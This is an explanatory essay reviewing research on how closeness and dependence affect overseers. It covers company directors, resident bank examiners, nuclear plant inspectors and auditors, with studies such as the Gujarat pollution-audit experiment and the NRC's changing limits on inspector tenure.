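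### Who should control the board

Some directors are also executives of the company. These inside directors know the business better than outside directors do, but they may want things that shareholders don't. Outside directors' interests are closer to the shareholders'. Harris and Raviv (2008), in *A Theory of Board Control and Size*, find that shareholders are sometimes better off when insiders control the board.

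Suppose a board must choose the size of a new factory. The insiders know the right size but enjoy running large factories, so they always build 20% too big. The outsiders want the right size but have to guess, and on average they miss it by 30%. If only the size of the mistake matters, shareholders should prefer the insiders, unless the outsiders could learn enough to miss by only 10%.

The insiders know that the outsiders will build something smaller than the insiders want, so they have a reason to exaggerate or withhold details if the outsiders ask them what size to build. Harris and Raviv therefore model communication between the groups as depending on who is in control. They also work out when the group in control would do better to let the other group decide.

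The two models offer different remedies for a board that knows too little. In Adams and Ferreira's model, managers may tell a friendlier board more. In Harris and Raviv's, shareholders may do better to let insiders decide, even though insiders will partly serve their own interests. Both models predict that outside control looks better when outsiders can get information easily, which researchers can test.

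### Companies choose their directors

Comparing companies with and without independent boards is a poor test of whether independence helps, because a company in trouble may bring in outside directors to reassure investors, just as supervisors may send more examiners to a troubled bank. In a survey of research on boards, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach suggest that many studies' results reflect both how companies select directors and what those directors then do. Harris and Raviv raise a similar doubt, because in their model profits, board control and the number of outside directors all influence one another.

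New American rules provided a better test. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required every member of a company's audit committee, the directors who oversee its accounts, to be independent. In 2003 the main stock exchanges also began requiring a majority of independent directors on the whole board. Some companies had to change their boards, while others already complied. In *When are outside directors effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) used this difference to estimate how outside directors affect company performance. In a 2007 draft, they reported that 36% of the companies in their sample would not have met the audit committee rule in 2000.

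They judged how hard each company was to learn about by looking at the stock market analysts who forecast its earnings. A company counted as easy if many analysts followed it, their forecasts were close together, and the forecasts turned out nearly right.

On average, adding outsiders made no clear difference to performance. The average hid two opposite effects, which Tung (2011), in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors*, reports for a 10% increase in the percentage of independent directors:

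| | Quarter of companies easiest to learn about | Quarter hardest to learn about |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 1.3% higher | 1.7% lower |
| Tobin's Q (market value relative to the cost of replacing the assets) | 8.1% higher | 15.8% lower |
| Annual stock return | 3.8% higher | 2.4% lower |

The companies in the first column improved when the rule forced them to change their boards, so their managers had probably been keeping outsiders off the board for their own comfort. If those companies had already had the best boards for their shareholders, the change could only have done harm. The old boards at the companies in the second column were apparently serving shareholders well.

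Duchin and colleagues also found that companies seem to take some of this into account when choosing their boards, although the effect is small. By one estimate, the percentage of independent directors was only 2.7% lower at the companies that were hardest to learn about than at the easiest.

The rules are a much better test than an ordinary comparison, but they didn't assign boards at random. Kay and Vojtech (2015), in *Corporate Governance Responses to Director Rule Changes*, point out that the companies the rules affected had chosen their earlier boards, and probably had characteristics that led them to those choices. In the 2007 draft, the two groups looked similar in 2000, with boards of about ten directors and returns on assets of around 15%. This is reassuring, though the groups could still have differed in unmeasured ways.

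The study did not observe what chief executives told their boards, which is a bigger problem for the disclosure argument. Outsiders may do badly at a company because it is complicated, even if the chief executive tells them everything. Duchin and colleagues also found no significant effect of directors' expertise on performance. Tung takes this as a sign that directors matter more as monitors than as advisers. If he is right, chief executives may have little reason to talk even to friendly boards, since in Adams and Ferreira's model they talk to get advice.

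Analysts are also an imperfect guide to what directors can find out. Directors have much better access to a company than analysts do, so a company that investors find hard to understand may be clear to its own board. Tung adds that managers influence analysts' forecasts through the guidance they give, so a company's score partly reflects how open its managers choose to be.

*Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* examined companies that had to make their boards much more independent. It found that the information gap between insiders and outsiders changed afterwards, and concluded that companies can adjust their transparency to suit a board's needs. A tougher board may then be able to get information that a chief executive would rather withhold, which would weaken Adams and Ferreira's case for friendliness. However, their argument depends on what a chief executive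 tells directors privately, which is different from what the company publishes.

Kim and Lu (2016), in *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, found that when regulation made boards more independent, chief executives became more connected to their other top executives, through appointments and existing social ties. This did not happen at companies that added independent directors with social ties to the chief executive, so ties to directors and ties to executives seem to substitute for each other. Companies with more connected executive teams had better operating performance where outsiders found information hard to get, but not where it was easy to get. This fits the idea that closeness is useful when information is hard to get, though the closeness here is between chief executives and their colleagues, not their overseers.

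### Friendly directors and the chief executive's pay

Setting the chief executive's pay is mostly a monitoring task for directors, so it is a good place to look for leniency.

Stock exchange rules look mainly at financial and family ties, so two old friends can count as independent of each other. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, looked for social ties at America's 100 largest companies between 1996 and 2005. They checked whether each director and the chief executive had overlapped at the same university, both served in the military, come from the same region, studied the same subject, or worked in the same industry. They classed a director with at least two such ties as socially dependent. By the usual definition, 87% of boards were independent, but only 62% were also socially independent.

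Boards that were independent only in the usual sense paid chief executives about as much as boards that weren't independent at all. According to Tung's account of the study, a socially independent board reduced the chief executive's total pay by an average of $3.3 million, when average pay was $12.8 million. After a 20% fall in the share price, a chief executive's pay fell by 10.2% less under a socially dependent board than under a socially independent one, and he was less likely to lose his job.

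Hwang and Kim estimated how much of each chief executive's pay came from having a socially dependent board, and found that higher amounts went with worse company performance over the next three years. This suggests that the friendly boards were weaker monitors. It also counts against the possibility that these chief executives had harder jobs, which would justify both higher pay and friendly advisers. If they had earned the extra money by running more difficult companies well, it should have gone with better performance.

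The study covers the largest American companies, where any benefit from friendly boards would be hard to detect. Many analysts follow these companies, so outsiders can learn a lot about them without the chief executive's help. The study therefore can't show what friendly directors do at a small company that few outsiders understand. It was also observational, so a powerful chief executive could have obtained both the friendly directors and the high pay.

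Other research on pay reached a similar conclusion. Knowledge at Wharton describes work by David Larcker and colleagues on 22,074 directors at 3,114 companies, which traced connections up to a dozen steps long. They concluded that chief executives earn more when they are friends with the people who set their pay, or even with friends of those people.

A director can also owe the chief executive her seat without being his friend. In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Coles, Daniel and Naveen measured the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office. As this share rose, his pay increased without becoming much more dependent on performance, and he became less likely to lose his job over poor results. The share of independent directors who had joined before him was a better guide to how well the board monitored than the share of all independent directors. Tung's main caveat about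 Hwang and Kim is that they didn't control for such influences, so some of the effect they attribute to shared backgrounds may be due to gratitude.

A stricter definition of independence would be difficult to write, because so many people share a region or an academic subject that disqualifying them all would leave few candidates. Tung suggests that judges may have to examine particular relationships after the fact, as a Delaware court did in 2003 in a case about the software company Oracle. Oracle had asked two Stanford professors to decide how to handle a lawsuit against some of its directors. One of those directors was a Stanford professor who had taught one of the two, and another had directed millions of dollars in donations to the university. The court doubted that the two could be impartial and let the lawsuit continue, although both might well have counted as independent under New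 York Stock Exchange rules.

### Friendly boards in acquisitions

When one company buys another, the buyer's board can help by advising the chief executive or by stopping him from overpaying, so acquisitions are a better test of Adams and Ferreira's argument than pay is.

Fracassi and Tate, in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance* (2012), studied ties between directors and chief executives at about 1,500 large American companies. Companies with more ties made more acquisitions that destroyed value. More powerful chief executives were also more likely to get directors with ties to them, so the selection problem arises here too. To address it, Fracassi and Tate used board changes that followed a director's death or retirement, and found that ties to the chief executive reduced the company's value. The reduction was largest at companies with few other checks on the chief executive.

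A director's death is unlikely to be related to anyone's plans for the board, so this design makes the comparison less affected by choices about who serves on it. Retirements are less useful for this purpose because a director may leave when she sees trouble coming. In both cases, the company still chooses the replacement.

Breno Schmidt's *Costs and Benefits of Friendly Boards during Mergers and Acquisitions* (2015) separated deals by what the buyer needed from its board. Buyers with friendlier boards did better on the stock market after announcing a deal when the board's advice was likely to be valuable, and worse when the need for monitoring was greater. This is close to what Adams and Ferreira would predict, and it is compatible with Fracassi and Tate's result if more deals need restraint than advice. But buyers still chose their boards, and a good stock market reaction doesn't show that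 the chief executive told his friends anything. Friendly directors may just have been better at giving him advice he would listen to.

Neither study gives shareholders much reason to fill a board with the chief executive's friends. An inside director with a reputation elsewhere may be a better way to get knowledge onto the board. *Are All Inside Directors the Same?* (2011) looked at executives who sit on both their own company's board and another company's. Companies with such directors performed better, especially where monitoring was difficult. They also made better acquisitions and overstated their earnings less often. A finance director whom other companies want on their boards has some reason to protect her good name, even when doing so displeases the chief executive. Better companies may also produce executives whom others want to appoint, but share prices rose when companies announced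 these outside appointments and fell when they announced departures. Investors may therefore have valued the outside seat itself, or they may have taken the appointment as a sign that the executive was good.

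## Do inspectors who work inside a bank or a plant see more or excuse more?

Unlike a company director, a resident examiner or inspector can look for herself, so what she finds out depends less on whether the people she checks like her. But she also spends far more time with them, which gives her more chances to adopt their point of view.

### Inside a large bank

More than one agency may have staff in the same bank. For example, the OCC examines national banks, while the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, supervises the companies that own them. Resident examiners usually divide the work by type of risk, so one might follow lending, another trading and a third computer systems. They read much of what the bank's managers read, such as risk reports, board papers and the findings of internal auditors, and they meet the managers regularly to ask about it.

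An examiner takes a finding to the lead examiner, who answers to senior officials at the agency. The agency then decides what to tell the bank to fix and how to rate it on CAMELS, the American scale from 1 (best) to 5 that covers capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A finding can therefore be dropped at several points. If findings have to get past three people who each let 80% through, only about half survive, even though none of the three is especially lenient.

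The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises some of the largest banks, had one group of staff who managed its relationships with particular banks and another who specialised in types of risk. It enlarged both by about a quarter after the 2008 crisis, according to the Federal Reserve's *FRB New York Operations Review Internal Team Scope Memorandum* (2009). Many of the recruits had worked in the industry, so they shared context with the banks before they became examiners. The memorandum calls their experience valuable but warns that such people can take time to develop a supervisor's perspective.

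### The case for capture

In late spring 2009, William Dudley, the president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study systemic risk, the danger that trouble at some banks will bring down the whole system. Beim (2014) told the US Senate that he had already done one study of bank examination and believed it had changed how examiners worked, so he was not a hostile outsider.

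According to CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014), Beim's 2009 report nevertheless found that some supervisors with offices inside major banks lacked the initiative to act on what they saw there, and that the New York Fed's culture did not encourage them to. Examiners said they needed senior managers' support when a bank complained about intrusive supervision, and that it was demoralising not to get it. Many had been reluctant to press banks to change, which some of the people Beim interviewed attributed to a lack of seniority and training.

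If that is right, the residents were detecting problems but doing too little about them. The reasons they gave, however, have little to do with liking bankers. A junior examiner who has to tell a head of trading that his controls are poor, and who expects her own boss to side with him, would probably keep quiet even if she were new to the bank. Moving her off-site wouldn't help much, but a more senior examiner with her boss's backing might do better on-site. Interviews at one institution just after a disaster also can't show whether off-site examiners would have been bolder.

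Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed as part of a wave of expert examiners and worked inside Goldman Sachs from November 2011 to May 2012. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of audio on the job, according to ProPublica's *The Carmen Segarra Tapes*. She concluded that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. ProPublica's *Carmen Segarra’s Secret Recordings from Inside New York Fed* describes a gruelling meeting in which her boss pressed her on that conclusion. She offered to go through the evidence with more senior officials and said they could overrule her once she had submitted her findings, but she would not withdraw the conclusion herself. The New York Fed later dismissed her. She says this was retaliation, while the New York Fed says it acted entirely on performance grounds.

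Segarra reached a critical conclusion about Goldman while working inside the bank as a resident examiner, although Senator Sherrod Brown took the recordings as confirmation that regulators are "too cozy toward the industry". She had been there for only a few months, so her case is consistent with leniency that grows over time, but a single examiner can't establish that. According to ProPublica, the resistance came from above her, after she had reached her conclusion. Her boss may have adopted the bank's outlook, or he may have sincerely disagreed about whether Goldman's existing documents amounted to a policy.

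In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the law professor James Kwak (2013) argues that regulators can come to favour an industry without being bribed, because they identify with its people, look up to them or know them socially. An examiner who wants clever, well-paid traders to think she is clever too has a reason to nod when they explain something, though she may not be aware of it.

Kwak's argument is hard to prove, as he conceded in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) after some readers asked how he could show that cultural capture happens. He wrote that regulatory decisions always have several sufficient causes, and that data on, for example, which regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children are hard to find. An agency may go easy on a bank because its staff admire the bankers, because it is short of lawyers, or because the bank is sound. To separate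 these causes, researchers need to compare how similar banks, or the same bank, fare under closer and more distant supervisors.

### When the local office closes

Many regulators have a head office with legal power over firms and local offices that monitor them. When a bank regulator closes a local office, the banks that office supervised keep the same regulator and rules, but their examiners are further away. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, by Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, compares these banks with similar banks at the same time and place.

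The banks became riskier after the local examiners' office closed. They paid out more cash, relied more on borrowed money and lent more than the comparison banks did, which left them less able to absorb losses and so more likely to fail. If the examiners had mainly been making excuses for the banks, the banks should have become safer once the office closed. *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks’ Risk Taking?* (2017) concludes that the benefits of local supervision outweigh any conflicts of interest that come with it.

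Regulators don't close offices at random, so the choice of comparison banks matters. An office might close because the local economy is weak, but that would affect neighbouring banks too and can't easily explain a gap between the two groups. It is harder to rule out that bankers read a closure as a sign that the regulator is losing interest in them, and might take more risk even if their examiners had stayed nearby. Gopalan and colleagues do report that the supervisor's distance from the bank was one of the ways the closures affected banks.

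Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, found a similar rise in lending and risk. During the 2008–09 crisis, banks that had lost their local regulatory office had larger loan losses and failed more often. They also found that nearby supervisors restrict large cash payouts, get banks to set money aside for bad loans sooner, and give advice that improves a bank's returns for the risk it takes.

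The advice may help explain why nearby examiners know more. A banker who gets useful advice from an examiner has a reason to share information with her, just as the chief executive in Adams and Ferreira's model does with his board.

These studies can't show whether placing examiners inside a bank would work better still, because examiners in an office across town probably visit several banks and go back to colleagues from their own agency. The studies may be a reasonable guide to the OCC's new limits on the number of days examiners spend at banks, since a limit, like an office closure, reduces contact without changing the regulator. But a closure probably reduces contact much more.

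### Two supervisors for one bank

State and federal examiners take turns inspecting state-chartered American banks. The federal examiners come from the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The schedule is fixed in advance, so a troubled bank can't arrange for the more lenient examiner to come next. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) used this rotation to compare how state and federal examiners treated the same bank. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reports that the study's main sample covered examinations between 1996 and 2010 of state banks with assets below $10 billion and a CAMELS rating of 3 or better. Examinations took place every 12 or 18 months, depending on the bank's size and condition.

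Agarwal and colleagues found that federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often as state supervisors did. Banks also reported more bad loans under federal supervision, and more capital relative to their risks. A federal examiner's arrival presumably doesn't cause borrowers to stop paying, so much of the increase in bad loans must have come from banks acknowledging loans that had already gone bad.

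The more lenient a bank's state supervisor was relative to its federal one, the more likely the bank was to end up in severe distress, according to Agarwal and colleagues. This is evidence against the possibility that the state ratings were fairer and the federal examiners needlessly harsh. Either the state examiners overlooked trouble or their leniency allowed it to grow.

Agarwal and colleagues trace the gap to two differences between state and federal supervisors. One is how much they care about the local economy. A downgraded bank may cut its lending, and a state official has more reason than a federal one to worry about the local builder who then can't get a loan. The supervisors also differ in staff and money, which may have nothing to do with leniency. An examiner with too little time or training can give a bank a good rating because she missed its bad loans.

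These results can be reconciled with the studies of office closures, in which local supervision made banks safer, because the two sets of studies vary different kinds of closeness. After a closure, the same agency supervises the bank from further away. When a federal examiner takes over from a state one, the agency and its priorities change, but the new examiner may work in the same place and read the same loan files. A regulator could therefore gain both from keeping its examiners near the banks and from making sure they don't answer to local politicians.

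### The revolving door

Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether state regulators go easy on banks because they hope to work for them, and found no support for this explanation.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, studied these job moves using the CVs that more than 35,000 current and former bank regulators had posted on a professional networking site. Both departures from regulation and arrivals rose when enforcement was intense, and arrivals rose more. If regulators were exchanging leniency for jobs, departures to banks should instead rise when enforcement is slack, because that is when regulators are doing the favours.

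Lucca and colleagues think "regulatory schooling" explains this better. On this view, banks hire former regulators for their knowledge of the rules, which is worth most when regulators enforce them strictly. An examiner who wants a bank job therefore gains little by being lenient. This is only partly reassuring, because she might also gain from rules so complicated that banks need to hire someone like her to understand them.

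The test uses broad flows of people, so it could miss a few corrupt bargains. If one examiner ignores a bank's bad loans and joins it a year later, while a hundred of her colleagues leave for ordinary reasons, the totals will hardly change. Regulators who post CVs online may also be more interested in changing jobs than those who don't.

An agency loses knowledge when its staff leave, even if they leave for honest reasons. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88% of people who started in regulation in 1988 were still there three years later, compared with 64% of those who started in 2008. The best-educated tended to leave soonest. The researchers warn that restricting moves into banking could make it even harder to attract and keep such people.

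### How local supervisors can know more and ask for less

A reform in Europe showed both effects of closeness. In 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) took over direct supervision of the euro area's most significant banks from national authorities, which kept supervising the smaller ones. *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) compared how much capital different banks had to hold against lending to the same firm. The comparison is clean because the firm is equally likely to go bankrupt whichever bank it has borrowed from.

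Banks under the ECB had to increase their capital for these loans relative to banks that stayed under national supervision. The ECB ended the preferential treatment that national supervisors had been giving larger banks. But large banks estimate the risk of their loans with their own statistical models, which supervisors check, and Haselmann and colleagues found that these models contained less information under central supervision. The tighter rules also moved some particularly risky business away from the larger banks, so part of the risk may have gone elsewhere.

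Some invented numbers show how a supervisor can be both better informed and more lenient, and what follows for the principal. Suppose a bank needs 100 of capital. A national supervisor's estimate is typically out by 10 in either direction, and she then asks for 15 less than she thinks right. A central supervisor's estimate is typically out by 20, but he makes no allowance. Statisticians often measure total error by adding the square of the typical random error to the square of the bias:

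national supervisor: 10² + 15² = 325

central supervisor: 20² + 0² = 400

For a single bank, the national supervisor comes slightly closer to the truth despite her leniency, but the central supervisor is more accurate for the banking system as a whole. If a hundred such banks need 10,000 between them and the errors are independent, most of the random errors cancel out, and the central supervisor's total will typically be within about 200 of the right figure. Leniency doesn't cancel out, so national supervisors will leave the system about 1,500 short. A principal may therefore prefer the national supervisor for finding the weakest bank and the central one for guarding against a general crisis.

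The principal could correct for uniform leniency by adding 15 to each national supervisor's figure, but preferential treatment for large banks makes this correction harder. Suppose national supervisors take 25 off a large bank's figure and nothing off a small one's. Their total error is then 725 for the large bank, much worse than the central supervisor's 400, and only 100 for the small bank. The principal should send the central supervisor to the large banks and leave the small ones to national supervisors, which is roughly how the euro area divides the work. However, central supervision still relies heavily on national supervisors' expertise, according to an ECB paper.

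### How long should a nuclear inspector stay?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors permanently at nuclear plants in 1978. According to the NRC's *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (1997), the agency had considered options ranging from occasional visits by regional staff to an inspector in the control room 24 hours a day. It chose full-time on-site inspectors because it wanted people who knew the condition of the plant, could check the company's claims for themselves and could respond quickly in an emergency.

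By 1980 Congress worried that resident inspectors might lack the technical breadth to oversee a whole plant, and that they might lose their objectivity through frequent contact with its staff. To protect their objectivity, the NRC chose mature inspectors, aimed to put at least two at each operating site, kept them in frequent contact with regional supervisors and limited each stay to three years. It has since changed the limit five times.

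| Year | Longest normal stay at one site | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 3 years | To protect objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | Inspectors were leaving, partly because moving house was expensive |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | To avoid losing experienced inspectors |
| 1988 | 5 years | To protect objectivity, get a fresh look at the plant and spread experience |
| 1997 | 7 years | To save money on relocation |
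| 2025 | 10 years | The NRC had trouble filling the posts |

The 1984 change followed an objection from GAO, which thought there were better ways to keep inspectors objective than forcing them to move. GAO noted that an inspector typically took one to two years to get to know a plant fully. An inspector who needs 18 months is fully proficient for half of a three-year stay, 70% of a five-year stay, 79% of a seven-year stay and 85% of a ten-year stay. GAO's argument is therefore strong against a three-year limit but rather weak for extending the limit from seven years to ten.

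Many inspectors left long before the limit. In November 1997, when the desired maximum was still five years, residents had been at their current site for an average of 1.36 years and senior residents for 2.13. Their completed stays would have been longer, but the average resident was probably still learning the plant while the NRC was debating whether inspectors stayed too long. In that fiscal year, 39 of about 175 inspectors left the programme.

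The NRC has never had much evidence about the limit's effects. Its 1997 paper states that experience showed the five-year rule had helped keep inspectors objective, but it offers no measurement of objectivity. The latest extension also rests on little evidence. Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, supported ten years because resident inspectors have to live near their plants, and having to move at least every seven years made the jobs hard to fill. According to NRC OIG (2025), the report of the agency's inspector general, NRC staff concluded that existing safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity from longer stays. When the commissioners approved the change in NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025), they asked staff to assess later how it had affected recruitment and retention. Staff could judge the change a success on those measures even if inspectors had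 become more lenient.

Other rules are meant to limit friendships without removing the inspector. The NRC discourages resident inspectors from joining social activities with plant employees and requires them to disclose existing relationships with plant staff or contractors (*Resident Inspector Program*, 2022). These rules may be hard to follow in a small town where the plant is the main employer.

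The NRC also tries to give resident inspectors experience of other sites. A manual issued in June (NRC, 2026), apparently for nuclear fuel facilities, requires residents to spend at least a week each year inspecting another site "to enhance objectivity". For reactor inspectors, the agency measures objectivity by whether they get varied experience, which is easier to count than whether they are lenient. That measure was rated red in 2025. The NRC blamed the government shutdown and expected the rating to recover in 2026.

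### The photograph at Davis-Besse

In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that boric acid from the cooling water had leaked onto the lid of the reactor vessel and eaten a cavity into it. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held in the coolant at that spot. GAO's *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Plant* (2004) includes a photograph of rust and boric acid on the lid that a resident inspector had seen during the refuelling shutdown in 2000. The on-site inspector had therefore seen a warning sign about two years before anyone found the cavity.

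The NRC's task force attributed the incident to three failures, rather than to the inspector becoming too friendly with the plant's staff. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a US Energy Department account, summarises them. The NRC, the plant's owner and the industry had failed to follow up on relevant experience. The owner had failed to make sure that safety problems got enough attention. And the NRC had failed to put together information that it already had or could have obtained. Only two such cases of corrosion had occurred before, both in 1987, and this one surprised the NRC and the industry.

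Access wasn't the main problem, because the photograph was useful only to somebody who knew what boric acid can do to steel, and much of that knowledge came from other plants. A resident inspector who has spent five years at one plant may be less likely to have it than a specialist who visits twenty. A shorter limit on stays would have brought in someone with no friends at Davis-Besse, but that would have helped only if the newcomer happened to know about corrosion. In 2013 the reviewers of the OCC had a similar worry about bank examiners who see only one bank.

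Familiarity could still have played a part. An inspector who sees white deposits at every shutdown, and hears each time that they are harmless, may stop finding them alarming. This can happen without any fondness for the staff, and an inspector new to the plant might well correct it. Davis-Besse is famous because the oversight failed, so we can't tell from it how often resident inspectors notice a leak in time.

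In March 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved shifting some inspections from specialists in regional offices to residents, and told staff to train the residents for the work. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) also reduces the engineering team inspection from once a year to once every three years. Residents will know their plants at least as well as before, but people who have seen the same equipment fail elsewhere will visit less often.

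## Do auditors go easier on clients they know or depend on?

The NRC pays its resident inspectors, so a nuclear plant can't replace an inspector because it dislikes her reports. Auditors seldom have this protection, because the company they audit usually chooses them, pays them and can hire someone else the next year.

An auditor may go easy on a client because she depends on its money or because she knows its people well. A long relationship tends to bring both, but either can exist alone. An auditor on her first visit may need the client's fee to pay her rent. A government auditor who has checked the same ministry for fifteen years may be good friends with its accountant, although the ministry has no influence over her salary.

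A principal can end an auditor's financial dependence on a factory without losing information, because being paid by the factory teaches her nothing about it. But if the principal replaces her with an auditor who doesn't know the factory, it loses the knowledge she gained through familiarity.

Fees are also an unusually convenient way to reward an auditor's silence. The client has to hire an auditor anyway, so keeping a lenient one costs nothing extra, and neither has to hide the payment.

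### Auditors whom the polluters chose

The best evidence on dependence comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

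The rules already limited familiarity, since a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Auditors who spend three days a year at a plant also have little chance to make friends there. In principle, the regulator could take away the licence of anyone who filed a false report.

Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). The average price was about 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. This resembles the form of collusion in which the agent pays the overseer in advance not to look.

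Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of the 473 plants eligible for these audits in two industrial regions to a reformed system.

| | Ordinary plants | Reformed plants |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
| Who re-measured the pollution | Nobody, until some unannounced checks late in the second year | Engineering colleges, for a random 20% of readings |
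| Reward for accuracy, second year only | None | Pay of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

The colleges measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually about ten days after the auditor did. They never audited plants of this class, so they weren't competing with the auditors for work. In the second year, the least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

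The late checks at ordinary plants show how much auditors underreported pollution under the old system. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (mostly soot and dust), while the colleges found that 59% did. Seventy-three percent of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges'.

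The colleges also found more very clean chimneys than the auditors had reported. A plant has no reason to pay for a report that makes it look dirtier than it is, so some auditors apparently wrote down a safe number without taking any measurements, rather than adjusting real ones.

Across all pollutants, 56% of the colleges' readings at ordinary plants were within the limit, while the auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher. The reform reduced this exaggeration by 23 points, or about four-fifths, but didn't end false reporting. At reformed plants, 39% of the auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'.

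Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm only with itself and found that its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at reformed plants than at ordinary ones. The firms had the same staff and equipment in both places, and they could spend any extra money from reformed plants on their other audits, so neither incompetence nor lack of money can explain the false reports.

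Some psychologists think auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't be impartial even if they try. The auditors in Gujarat changed their reports quickly when the incentives changed, so most of them presumably knew their earlier reports were wrong. But a pollution reading requires little judgement. An accountant who has to estimate what a half-built hotel is worth could favour her client without realising it, and better incentives might then help much less.

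### What the plants did, and which part of the reform worked

When the researchers measured pollution about six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the ordinary ones. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a reading from the average. Most of the improvement was in waste water, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty ordinary plants, and it shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped.

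The dirtiest plants made almost all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It warned of closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant exceeded the limit by less than 50%, but in more than 70% of cases when a plant emitted over ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor, because the regulator would probably do little about the report.

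The experiment can't show which part of the reform made auditors more honest, since every reformed plant got the whole package. To separate the parts, the researchers would have needed to try different combinations at different plants, such as random assignment without re-measurement, and they had too few plants for that.

They also doubted that the parts would work alone. If a central fund paid the auditors but plants still chose them, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would get more work. If auditors were assigned at random but paid the old price, they couldn't afford to take the measurements. Without re-measurement, a better-paid auditor could go on inventing numbers and keep the extra money, or give some of it back to the plant.

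Paying auditors for accuracy and re-measuring pollution at the plants they audited may each have had a separate effect. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling during the first year, then rose by 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began. Auditors also became more accurate at ordinary plants after the colleges began re-measuring there. But the researchers didn't randomise either change, so something else could have caused these results.

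The experiment therefore doesn't prove that being paid by a plant corrupts an auditor whatever else the principal does. In the theory of random external audits, frequent checks can keep an overseer honest if she has enough to lose. Perhaps re-measurement and a serious threat of losing their licences would have kept auditors honest even if the plants still paid them. Duflo and colleagues think re-measurement alone would give weak incentives, because lenient auditors would still find it easier to get hired again.

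Auditors of company accounts may behave better than those in Gujarat, since a scandal involving one client could cause a large audit firm to lose many others. But dependence on clients seems to matter in more concentrated markets too. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia's comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake.

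### Do long relationships lead to more fraud?

Carcello and Nagy (2004), in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, compared American companies that the authorities had cited for fraudulent reporting between 1990 and 2001 with companies that had not been cited. Fraud was more likely in the first three years of an audit firm's relationship with a client, and they found no evidence that it was more likely in long relationships. This doesn't fit the idea that familiarity makes auditors lenient, since leniency should make fraud more common at companies that have kept the same auditor for many years.

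Myers, Myers and Omer (2003) reached a compatible result by studying accruals, the part of a company's profit that comes from accounting entries rather than cash. Managers can improve reported profit by choosing convenient estimates, such as of how many customers won't pay their bills. The study found that extreme accruals were less common the longer an auditor had worked with a client.

A new auditor may miss fraud because she doesn't know the business. A supermarket's auditor needs to know how much fruit normally rots before she can tell whether someone is inventing losses. But there are other explanations for a link between new auditors and fraud. A manager who is planning fraud may first get rid of an auditor who knows the company well. Young companies, which necessarily have new auditors, may also commit more fraud because they are desperate to grow.

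Famous cases can make long auditor appointments look more harmful than they are. Several well-known American frauds, such as those at Equity Funding and the electronics chain Crazy Eddie, lasted for years, which seems to support the idea that auditors become too cosy with their clients. Smith, in *The Effects of Auditor Tenure on Fraud and Its Detection*, warns that such failures can mislead unless one also considers how a long appointment affects the auditor's effort and the client's temptation to cheat. More simply, if a fraud runs for eight years under one auditor, she has been there for at least eight years when it comes to light, even if friendship had nothing to do with it.

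These studies measure how long an audit firm has had a client. The firm's staff may have changed several times in that period, so the studies are a poor guide to what happens between two people who know each other.

### Auditors and executives from the same university

Guan, Su and colleagues (2016), in *Do school ties between auditors and client executives influence audit outcomes?*, studied Chinese auditors who had attended the same university as an executive of the company they audited. These auditors were more likely to give the company a favourable opinion, especially when it was in financial distress.

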